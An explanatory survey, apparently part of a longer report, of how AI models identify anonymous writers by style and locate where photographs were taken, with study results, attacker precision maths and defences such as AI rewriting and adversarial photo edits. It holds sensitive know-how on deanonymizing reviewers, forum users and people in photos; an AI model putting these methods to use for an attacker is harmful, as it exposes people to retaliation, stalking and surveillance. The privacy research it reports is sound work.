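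Burrows' Delta is a standard measure of the distance between two styles. For each feature, such as the frequency of "but", it first works out how many standard deviations a writer is above or below the average. This number is the writer's z-score. The distance between writers A and B is the average gap between their z-scores over all *n* features:

Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) ∑ᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares the styles of AI models by their use of 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting.

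Counting words in this way requires a lot of text. If someone uses "whilst" three times in every 1,000 words, one would expect 30 uses in a 10,000-word essay but only 0.6 in a 200-word forum comment, which may not contain the word at all.

In a classic 1964 study, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used function words to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers*. Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information. In 2012 Narayanan, who had worked on the Netflix attack, and colleagues tried to pick out authors among 100,000 blogs, which takes nearly 17 bits.

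Language models offer another way to measure style, because a model trained on one person's writing should predict that person's other texts unusually well. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate GPT-2 model on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that R. P. Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need a separate model for each author. It measures how well the style of one text carries over to another, using the probabilities from a single general model, and it works better with larger models.

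All these methods compare the unsigned text with samples of each candidate's writing, so they need a list of candidates. Early in 2026 it was unclear whether language models could work without one. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had very limited success both at proposing candidates on its own and at picking the right author when that author was among them. Comparing embeddings, which works well for matching accounts by content, did not help much, because embeddings capture the topic of a text better than its style.

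### Journalists who tested themselves

The journalist Kelsey Piper used to give each new model 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and ask who had written it. The models usually gave flattering wrong answers. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, according to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). A friend got the same result on another computer, so the model probably did not take Piper's name from her account.

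Other journalists then tried it. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, though a published book may have been in the training data. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that when the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle used an unpublished novel, Claude needed 1,132 words to identify her as the author.

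These are a few people with an unusual amount of signed writing online. Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and the model could not identify them. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills cites this result as a reason for most people to worry less.

### One text and no candidates

Desai and colleagues tested the same ability on 18,677 texts. Each model had to name who wrote a single text using only that text and what it had learned in training, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The researchers removed bylines, email addresses and similar direct identifiers but left in citations, including those to the writer's own work.

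A model might simply remember a text together with its author's name. To prevent this, the researchers used only texts that had never been public or that appeared online after Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. (Claude Fable 5.2 is newer, but its stated knowledge ends in June 2026.)

The largest set consists of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote anonymously for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. A team member who had been programme co-chair of the conference ran this part himself so that his colleagues did not have access to the reviews.

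The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. For papers, any co-author counted as right, and for Reddit comments the answer had to be the exact username.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Unpublished reviews by six people (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
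| Published journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers on language processing (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories and novel excerpts (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Fable 5.2 did best on every kind of text, and DeepSeek, the only open-weight model, did worst on nearly all of them. The comparison slightly favours Fable 5.2, which ran at high reasoning effort while Opus, Argon and Sol ran at medium. But in a smaller Reddit test with both Claude models at medium effort, Fable 5.2 still named 69% of the accounts it had any information about, against 56% for Opus 5.5. The ICML figure falls to 50.2% if abbreviated first names and missing middle names count as errors.

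The published reviews come from 47 journals that reveal their reviewers' names. Fable 5.2 identified 78% of the reviewers for journals in the *Nature* family, many of them prominent experts. Accuracy was lower for the other journals, which reduces the overall average. Opus 5.5, for example, identified 57% of the *Nature* reviewers but only 13% of the rest.

An attacker can use Fable 5.2's stated confidence to pick out the answers that are likely to be right. For the texts that had appeared online, a quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who kept only those answers would have the right author for about 22% of the texts, compared with 27% if they accepted every answer. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's stated confidence is useless for this purpose, since it averaged 43%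 while only 5% of its answers were right.

### What gives a writer away

The most obvious clue is a citation of the writer's own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves in a published review, but only 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained a self-citation, so these account for a minority of the successes. Among the papers, the figures were 72% with a self-citation and 42% without.

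A paper's topic helps a great deal in identifying who wrote it. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers, one junior and one senior, who work on the problem. It named a co-author of 12% of the papers from five keywords, and of 53% from the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named a co-author of 76%. The title and abstract were therefore enough for most of the successes, though they contain little prose from which to recognise a writer's style.

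A paper's topic reveals much less about its reviewer than the review does. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time when given the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% when it had the review. Style doesn't explain the whole difference, because a review also reveals which earlier work its writer knows and what kind of objection they raise.

The models had to explain their answers, and they usually cited both content and style. In one case, a reviewer for a *Nature* journal had described themselves as mainly a wellbeing researcher and made a specialist point about economic growth. Fable 5.2 explained that the argument narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and that British spelling with slightly non-native syntax ruled out most of those, so spelling and grammar served as quasi-identifiers. Style can count for more in fiction. Fable 5.2 attributed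 a new story to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates partly because its sentences often dropped the subject or began with "For".

The explanations differ between right and wrong answers, though an explanation is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. For the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was more often right when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and more often wrong when it cited the layout of the review.

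Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Among the unpublished reviews, the rate was 68% for ordinary reviews and 31% for the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write, although all the summaries came from two people.

### Whose writing a model knows

A text's length and topic affect identification less than the model's prior familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues measured this familiarity by giving each model only a name or username and asking it twice to rate how familiar that person was from 0 to 3. They averaged the two ratings.

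Fable 5.2 then tried five times to name the author of each Reddit comment. It was right every time for 92.7% of the 96 comments by the 39 accounts it rated 3, but for only one of the 281 comments (0.4%) by accounts it rated 0. Luck played little part, since its answers were right in all five runs for 25% of all the comments, wrong in all five for 63%, and mixed for only 12%. For the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 76% of cases when it rated them 3 and in none when it rated them 0.

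The rating probably reflects how much of a person's writing was in the training data. Outsiders cannot inspect that data, but a person's public activity is a rough guide to it. Fable 5.2 named the username behind 13% of comments by Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, and 69% for users with more than 500. In fiction, it identified the writer of 4% of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and of every story by someone with more than 10,000 ratings there. The model's own rating predicted identification better than recent activity did. In a random pair of accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time, but more recent activity only 78% of the time.

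People could use the same question to check their own exposure, but a low rating does not guarantee anonymity. Of Argon's 126 correct answers on Reddit, 70 were for accounts it had rated below 1.5.

More reasoning helps a model most when it is naming authors it has learned only a little about. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 accounts. The table shows the percentage of correct usernames at the lowest and highest reasoning effort, with the accounts grouped by each model's own rating.

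| Familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, low | Fable 5.2, maximum | Opus 5.5, low | Opus 5.5, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| A little | 8.0 | 38.2 | 11.2 | 33.6 |
| Moderate | 69.7 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 76.0 |
| High | 88.1 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 87.8 |

For Fable 5.2, the "a little" group has only 19 accounts, so the rise from 8% to 38% is imprecise. Among accounts with valid answers at both settings, the rise is from 8% to 44%. Most of the gain came at the highest setting, which is above the one Fable 5.2 used in the main tests, so those results may understate what it can do. Similarly, reasoning helps models recall rarely mentioned facts more than well-known ones, presumably because they can recall the well-known ones without it.

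### A username is not a person

A model that names the username behind a Reddit comment has matched the text to a pseudonym but has not re-identified anyone. Reddit already shows the username, so the result matters only if the same person writes somewhere without it, for instance in an anonymous complaint or from a second account. Desai and colleagues did not test that directly. They did include 47 comments by accounts that had posted nothing in the same forum during the previous year. Fable 5.2 named the username for only one of these comments, and Opus 5.5 for none. Some of these accounts may have been new or inactive everywhere, but the result raises the possibility that models recognise people less well outside their usual communities.

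An attacker would still need to link the username to a real name, for example by having an agent search for the facts in that account's posts. Each step can fail, and if the username is wrong, the search would target the wrong person.

The success rate also varied widely around the 31% average, depending on the community. Fable 5.2 named the username behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology. All the comments had at least 200 words, far more than many people write in one post. Active users contributed more of the comments, and Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 users at least once.

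Models can also forge a person's style. Given only a username and a forum for each of 565 accounts, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in each account's style, then tried to name the author of each imitation without being told the target. Among the 166 accounts that it knew well and could identify from real comments, it named the imitated user for at least one of the two imitations in 74 cases. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, and they might not have fooled human readers. Still, a model's judgment that a text sounds like someone is weak evidence that they wrote it.

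### Anonymous peer review

With peer reviews, by contrast, a correct answer is a real name. A rejected author who wants to know who reviewed their paper can also narrow the search, because conferences often publish lists of their reviewers. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list for 2020, along with 2,000 of the reviews. The list raised accuracy from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so Fable 5.2 was right about nine times in ten when the reviewer was listed.

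Double-blind review also hides the paper's authors from its reviewers. This protection was already weak before language models. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Hill and Provost that identified authors 40 to 45% of the time from their citations alone, and a 2023 study by Bauersfeld and colleagues that did so 73% of the time from the text and references.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether two older open models could pick a paper's last author from five names, given only the title and abstract. When the other four people worked in the same field as the author, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right person first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. This rose to 69% when the other four were picked at random from many fields. The other model, Llama 3 70B, ranked the right person first 37% of the time when the other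 four came from a second database and did research closer to the paper's. These models could help a reviewer narrow down who wrote a paper but could rarely settle the question.

Gloire and Mitra emphasise that the model did nearly four times as well as 20 graduate researchers, who ranked the right person first only 11% of the time. That comparison is doubtful, and guessing is a safer baseline, because the researchers did worse than chance. They ranked the right person last in 39% of cases, when guessing would give 20%, which suggests a problem with the task or the scoring.

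In early trials, the same two models could not produce usable answers without a list of names. Without a list, Opus 5.5 named a co-author of about half of Desai and colleagues' 34 papers from the title and abstract. The tests differ in several ways, including that Opus 5.5 could give two names and was counted correct if either matched any co-author, but newer models clearly depend less on being given a list.

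Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, doubts that universities will want to trust authors not to look up their reviewers. A reader replied that philosophy already relies on such trust, since reviewers could often find a paper's author through conference talks or online drafts. That is a fair point about authors, but unpublished reviews can't be traced through talks or drafts.

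Reviewers who are identified risk retaliation. Weinberg notes that those who sign their reviews tend to be senior and secure. Junior reviewers have more to lose, but they may also be harder to recognise. In the set of reviews by six people, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior people and 23% of those by the other four. Junior reviewers will lose some of this protection as they publish more.

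### Disguising a style with AI

One possible defence is to have a language model reword a text before posting it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts twice, keeping the meaning but making the style harder to recognise. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 named the author before and after, averaged over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of correct answers lost |
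|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews | 41% | 16% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 38% |
| Published reviews | 21% | 15% | 29% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 10% |

Rewriting helped most with the unpublished reviews, though these come from only six people. It hardly protected papers, because their topic remains after the wording changes. It also did little for well-known storytellers. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The study tested only Opus 5.5 and Argon on the rewritten texts, so it doesn't show how well rewriting works against Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study.

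Other research helps explain why rewriting only partly works. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Polishing made the texts more alike in style, with 21 to 50% less variance in the complexity of the writing, but left their content, such as topics and arguments, almost unchanged. Sourati and colleagues also found that the writing in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts became more uniform after ChatGPT's release. They did not test whether anyone became harder to identify.

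Authors seem to be much harder to identify when AI writes the whole text. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, classed published reviews as human, mixed or AI. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the reviews classed as human, 24% of those classed as mixed and 3.5% of those classed as AI. However, the three groups contain different reviewers, and those who leave the writing to AI may also be less well known and so harder to name.

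## Finding where a photograph was taken

A photograph can reveal where someone was even if the text posted with it does not. Phones often store GPS coordinates in the image file as hidden data, called metadata, which anyone with the original file can read without AI. Deleting the metadata removes these coordinates, but a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, can often infer the location from the picture alone.

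### How a model places a picture

Each visible clue rules out some places, much as each fact about a person shrinks the anonymity set. Plants indicate the climate, shadows can indicate the hemisphere, and road markings differ between countries. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected explanations from three top players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players use Google Street View images to work out their location. One example of a clue is a short roadside post with a reflector and a black cap, which points to Austria or the former Yugoslavia.

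*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro combined clues to place a street scene in Jakarta. The words "khusus inap" and "keluar" suggested Indonesia or Malaysia. A railway company's logo, a monument in the distance and the name Gambir then narrowed the location to one station.

Across 300 street views, Gemini mentioned building style in 97% of cases, but its guesses were most accurate when it mentioned a station, bus stop or airport, and next most accurate when it mentioned written text. About half its guesses were within 1 km of the right place, but its average error was 141 km. Zhang and Cheng suggest that a decisive clue leads the model straight to the right place, and that without one it has to rely on features such as Spanish colonial architecture, which is found in cities on several continents.

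The clues a model mentions are only a rough guide to how it reached its answer. Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to state a conclusion first and then justify it, sometimes with details that are not in the picture. The experts' explanations scored an average of 57 out of 100 for agreement with one another, while the best model's explanations scored 44 for agreement with the experts'.

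### How accuracy depends on the picture

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images without metadata. On images resembling social-media posts, the best model, GPT-4.1, located 61% to within 1 km. On generic street views from around the world, it located only 11.6% to within 100 km, and no other model did better.

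The 61% is probably too high for ordinary photos, because about 85% of the images in that set contain text. The set has 1,000 images, but all 25 models' scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers used only 100 of the images. On two sets of photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, GPT-4.1's guesses were within 1 km of the correct location for 19% of photos in one set and 23% in the other.

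Zhang and Cheng report a much better result for street views, with Gemini 2.5 Pro locating 49% of them to within 1 km. But the locations were all near the centres of the world's 1,000 most populous cities, and each image combined views in four directions, while a holiday photo usually shows only one.

*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) gives a better idea of the risk because it tested models on private photos. Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photos in California themselves, including staged selfies and pictures of homes, and called the set DoxBench. They counted a guess as precise if it was within 564 metres, the limit that California's privacy law uses for "precise geolocation". Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was precise for 19.7% of the photos, and GPT-5's for 17.4%. The 268 people recruited online for comparison, who had little or no experience of this task, scored 6.0%.

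The models were worst at working out where the most sensitive photos were taken. Their average accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for pictures of people in public places, and another three points lower for pictures of people at home. Average accuracy was 3.5% when the clues were in a reflection, such as in a car door.

The most recent test of this kind, *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), used 525 outdoor photos from around the world and excluded any with famous landmarks or direct indications of the location. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, placed 25.7% of them within 1 km of the true location and 58.5% within 25 km, at about $0.17 per photo. Many of the photos came from collections that have been public for years, so some may have been in the model's training data. The study found that broad features such as climate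 or terrain usually identify only the region, while small local details identify the street.

### Comparisons with human players

Models are now far better than casual players of location-guessing games at working out where a street scene is. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues let models take up to eight actions, turning or moving, at each of 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. Gemini 3 Flash named the right city half the time, with a median error of 5 km. Six volunteers, all beginners or intermediate players, named the right city 7% of the time, with a median error of 996 km.

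The model was more accurate when it could move around. With four fixed views of each place, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 119 km. An attacker with a single photo has even less to work from, so the 5 km figure does not apply to them. Accuracy also differed sharply between cities in developed and developing countries.

The best players still seem to have a small lead. In Talreja and colleagues' test, the three experts named the right country for 90 to 97% of scenes, compared with 88% for GPT-5 and 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the finals of the game's world championships. A guess with an error of *d* kilometres scores

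S(*d*) = 5000 · exp(−10*d*/*D*)

where *D* is the size of the map, about 14,917 km. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with an average of 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km.

That comparison favors each side in some ways. The players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps but no map. Taking the better of two human guesses also makes the players look stronger than either was individually. When Mao and colleagues stopped the models from moving, which saved steps, Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 points, equivalent to a guess about 110 km from the true location. They did not test the newer Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, so the experts' lead may already be gone.

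Some models also have low averages despite considerable skill. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points on another 80 locations because it usually abstained, but it averaged 4,324 on the about 23 locations it answered. An attacker who tries many photos could ignore the ones without an answer.

### What search tools add

Some models can zoom in on a small sign or search the web for a shop's name. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that first rates how hard a picture is to place. For harder pictures, it can also crop to the most informative parts, run a reverse image search to find similar pictures online, and read the pages where they appear.

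The agent was about 3 to 5% more accurate than OpenAI's o3 model, and up to 8% more accurate than GPT-4o on difficult pictures. It also cut "unknown" answers by more than half. Search therefore seems to help most when a model would otherwise not name a location.

Mao and colleagues found the same for Kimi K2.5, which abstained on 47 of 122 locations without web search and on only four with it. Web search also nearly doubled its average score on the championship rounds, but improved the scores of only seven of 13 models on those rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps on searches and scored zero on all 42 rounds.

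### From a place to a person

These scores measure distance, so none of them is a re-identification rate. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre. If a photo shows the poster's home, and 5,000 people live in that circle, correctly placing the home inside it shrinks the anonymity set from eight billion to 5,000. That provides nearly 21 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person.

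A house number or the view from a window may narrow a photograph's location to one building, and a directory or property register may list who lives there. If the building is a workplace, a staff page may list who works there. For example, if an unnamed optician posts a picture of the street outside their shop, and the shop's website names three opticians, only three candidates remain.

Several photos can also reveal a routine. Suppose one set of pictures places someone's home within a square kilometre with 5,000 residents, and another places their workplace in a different part of the city. If one in 200 of those residents works in that area, 25 people fit both locations. An approximate age or a visible uniform could then be enough to identify the person.

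Agents in the Swiss experiment by Thees and colleagues correctly named 18 of 43 volunteers from their exact home and work addresses. Photos rarely reveal exact addresses, so the success rate from photos would probably be lower.

Often the attacker already knows who the person is and wants to find them. In a Japanese case reported in 2019, a stalker used reflections in a singer's eyes in her selfies to work out where she lived, then assaulted her. At the time, the public had no easy access to AI models that could identify where a photo was taken. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and the publication of private details among the immediate risks now that such models are widely available.

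### Changing the picture before posting it

Blurring or cropping out the obvious clues offers limited protection because others usually remain, as Luo and colleagues found when they blurred the relevant details in their photos. When Mao and colleagues removed the top or bottom half of every view, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%.

Another approach is to change many pixels by amounts that people hardly notice. Software searches for a change that misleads the model without altering any colour value by more than a set limit. Luo and colleagues tried a version meant to make models refuse to answer, with a limit of 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. It reduced usable answers, but it also made models worse at reading text and answering ordinary questions about the picture. Random noise helped only when it was strong enough to spoil the image.

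Altering a photograph to mislead a model about its location often fails against commercial models because outsiders cannot inspect them. The software has to find a change that misleads a substitute model, and that change may not mislead the real one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* that protections designed for simpler image-recognition models are ineffective against models that reason in several steps. Their alternative, ReasonBreak, targets the concepts that this reasoning depends on.

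*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that alters photos to make them harder to locate. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. During those steps, the program makes small changes to a compressed version of the photo, then turns it back into an image. It chooses the changes with GeoCLIP, a model trained to match photos with GPS coordinates, and limits changes to shapes and edges. Across five commercial reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than 5% of guesses about the altered photos were within 1 km of the true location.

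These subtle changes mainly hide the street and city. To hide the region or country as well, Wang and colleagues replaced visible features with different objects or textures. This reduced accuracy to 0% for the region and 20% for the country, but the picture no longer shows what was really there.

Shi and colleagues developed GeoShift, a defence that makes a photo appear to have been taken somewhere else. It picks a false location with a similar climate and landscape, then edits the small details that would reveal the true one. Gemini 3 Flash placed 135 of the 525 original photos within 1 km of their true location, but only 20 after the edits. The median error rose from tens of kilometres to more than 1,000 km. Attacks that discarded conflicting clues or suggested several places recovered some, but not most, of the lost accuracy.

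The edited photos look much like the originals, which may be enough for someone posting a selfie. But false details would mislead people looking at a news photo or a picture of a house for sale. The protection also stays the same once a photo is posted, while an attacker can try again with every new model.

The GEO-Detective study also tested a visible watermark stating that geolocation is not allowed. With the watermark present, neither the agent nor ordinary models guessed the location. A watermark is easy to add, but every viewer sees it, and it works only if the model follows the instruction.

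### Models that answer less precisely

Developers can also train a model to give only as much location detail as a picture warrants, whereas refusing all location requests would stop a tourist from identifying a landmark. An early study, *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024), by Mendes, Chen and colleagues, found that a model needed only instructions to detect when a conversation revealed a country or city. Reliably detecting finer details, such as the name of a restaurant, seemed to require training on labelled examples.

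Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, had annotators decide whether a model should give the exact place, only the city or country, or no location for each of 1,200 photos. The guidelines favoured giving no location for photos of children or political protests, for example. When asked where a photo was taken, the best of 14 models gave the appropriate level of detail 49.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. GPT-5 gave too much detail for 47.6% of the photos.

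Yang and colleagues compared how often the 14 models chose the appropriate privacy level from a list with how often their ordinary answers matched that level. Seven models did better when choosing from the list. GPT-5, for example, chose correctly 64.7% of the time, but its ordinary answers matched the appropriate level only 45.3% of the time. The other seven did better in their ordinary answers.

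Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found a gap like GPT-5's inside small open models. Before a model begins its answer, its internal state *h*, a long list of numbers, already contains information about the appropriate level. Their method, called steering, estimates that level and then adjusts the state while the model writes:

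*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the average difference between the model's states for more and less detailed answers, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If the estimated level is the city or country, the method makes no adjustment. The table compares steering with fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. The figures are percentages of answers.

| Model and method | Appropriate detail | Too much detail | Too little detail |
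|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | 47.3 | 43.6 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, steering | 58.5 | 30.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning | 64.2 | 13.2 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, unchanged | 38.7 | 40.7 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, steering | 54.3 | 28.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuning | 60.5 | 12.3 | 27.2 |

Fine-tuning cut excessive detail by about 70% in both models, but it made more answers too vague to be useful. Steering caused little or no increase in overly vague answers, but it left more than a quarter of answers too detailed. Neither method protects a photo from someone who uses a model without these changes.

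## How far the test results apply to ordinary people

To score an attack, researchers need to know who each person is. They can't know this for someone who has stayed anonymous, so most tests use people who have revealed their identity somewhere. Those people are probably easier to identify than most people.

### Who is in the tests

The 995 Hacker News accounts whose owners had linked to LinkedIn make up only about 1% of the pool that Lermen and colleagues searched. The 25 academics in one of the Reddit tests had usernames that revealed their real names. Wen and Li used people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA. The studies of Anthropic's scientists focused on interviews that discussed a publication or past research. In the tests of writing style, the models mostly recognised writers who were well represented in their training data.

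Lermen and colleagues accept that this probably makes their recall too high. Even among people who had posted their LinkedIn addresses, the researchers' web-search agent identified 67% of the Hacker News users but only 25% of those asking for comments on their CVs.

Splitting one account in two avoids the need for people who reveal their names, but it requires a long posting history.

Another option is to have whoever holds the true identities check the guesses, as the Swiss court, Google and a former ICML co-chair did. The people in those tests had not revealed their identities. Models identified almost no one in the court rulings and search records, but named the reviewer correctly for more than half of the ICML reviews. The ICML rate was higher partly because reviewers publish a lot under their own names.

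Some features of the tests make recall too low. Lermen and colleagues removed personal websites and account names from the profiles, and a careless pseudonymous user might leave these in. Models also keep improving. On 143 of Wen and Li's invented interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95%. (Both figures are high because at least one model had already solved each of these interviews, and part of the gap may be due to the size of the models.)

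Precision can be lower for ordinary people even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same, because it also drops when there are fewer correct guesses. Lermen and colleagues argue that their rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile.

In Wen and Li's results, for example, 90% of the names that models gave confidently for professors were correct, compared with 48% for actors. The models gave about six confident wrong names per 100 attempts in both groups, but they gave 51 confident correct names per 100 attempts for professors and only six for actors. An attacker who targets people with fewer distinctive details online could therefore end up with a list of names that is half wrong, without making more mistakes per attempt.

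### Real interviews and invented ones

The best configurations named 47.0 to 48.3% of the people in Wen and Li's invented interviews. When they ran an agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they counted 43 verified matches, or 3.4%.

On its first pass through the real interviews, the agent gave a confident answer for 124. It named an individual in 61 of those cases, but in three it had found a business and in 60 it had found Anthropic's dataset itself. Wen and Li then reran those 60 cases, which produced 11 more names.

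The researchers ran the agent up to four times on each of these 72 interviews. A match passed if the same person came up in at least three of the four runs, at least twice with high confidence. Only 42 of the 72 passed. A second method, which looked for published works that fitted an interview, added one more match, bringing the total to 43.

"Verified" here means that the agent's answer was consistent. Nobody confirmed the names with the interviewees, and an agent can make the same mistake in every run.

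The two results differ widely for several reasons. Everyone in the invented interviews has a web page, and a model wrote the interviews from facts on those pages. Of the 1,250 real interviews, 1,000 were with people in all kinds of work, who may have little about them online or may not have mentioned what is there. Matches were more common among the 125 scientists than in the other groups, and only three of the 125 creative professionals had a match.

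Wen and Li also used different methods for the real and invented interviews. For most of the work on the real ones, they used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and required it to repeat its answer. On the invented ones, they tested stronger models and scored the answers more leniently. The scoring explains only part of the gap in results, since GPT-5.6 Terra correctly named about a third of the people even counting only its confident answers.

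Neither figure is a rate for the general population. The 47 to 48% applies to people who had sought public attention, and Wen and Li warn against generalizing from it. The 3.4% applies to professionals who agreed to discuss their use of AI at work. It could be too high, because some of the 43 names may be incorrect, or too low, because a stronger model would probably have found more people.

### When most targets have no match

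In most of these tests, every target has a match to find. But when an attacker goes through a whole forum, many users may have no LinkedIn profile, staff page or second account to find, and any name the attacker gives for them will be wrong.

Let π be the share of targets who have a match. Among those, let T be the share the attacker names correctly and F the share the attacker names wrongly. Among the targets with no match, let P be the share for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. Out of *N* targets, the attacker then gives π*NT* correct names, π*NF* wrong names for people who have a match, and (1 − π)*NP* wrong names for people who don't. Precision is the number of correct names divided by the total, and *N* cancels out:

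precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)P)

Suppose that T is 0.4, F is 0.02 and P is 0.01, so the attacker wrongly names only one in 100 of the people who have no match. For 10,000 targets, the results are:

| Share with a match (π) | Correct names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 20 | 90 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 99 | 28% |

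The attacker's method is equally good in all three rows. Precision falls because people without a match increasingly outnumber those with one, until even a 1% error rate produces more wrong names than right ones.

The same program can therefore be reliable for one attacker and useless for another. A manager who wants to know who wrote a comment in an anonymous staff survey has a complete list of candidates, so π is close to 1. A stranger trying to identify everyone on a forum may have a much lower π. A low π may also explain why, in the test on Google's search records, only about 8% of the matches that Google could confirm or rule out were correct.

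An attacker can compensate by naming someone only when the evidence is very strong. To estimate how well this works, Lermen and colleagues ran the search and reasoning stages, without the tournament, on about 5,000 Reddit histories that had a match in the pool and another 5,000 that did not. When every query had a match, recall at 90% precision was 47.8%. When only one query in 10,000 had a match, it was still about 9%.

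This is possible because a stricter cut-off can reduce P much faster than T. Here, T fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. To keep 90% precision when one query in 10,000 has a match, P can be at most about one in a million.

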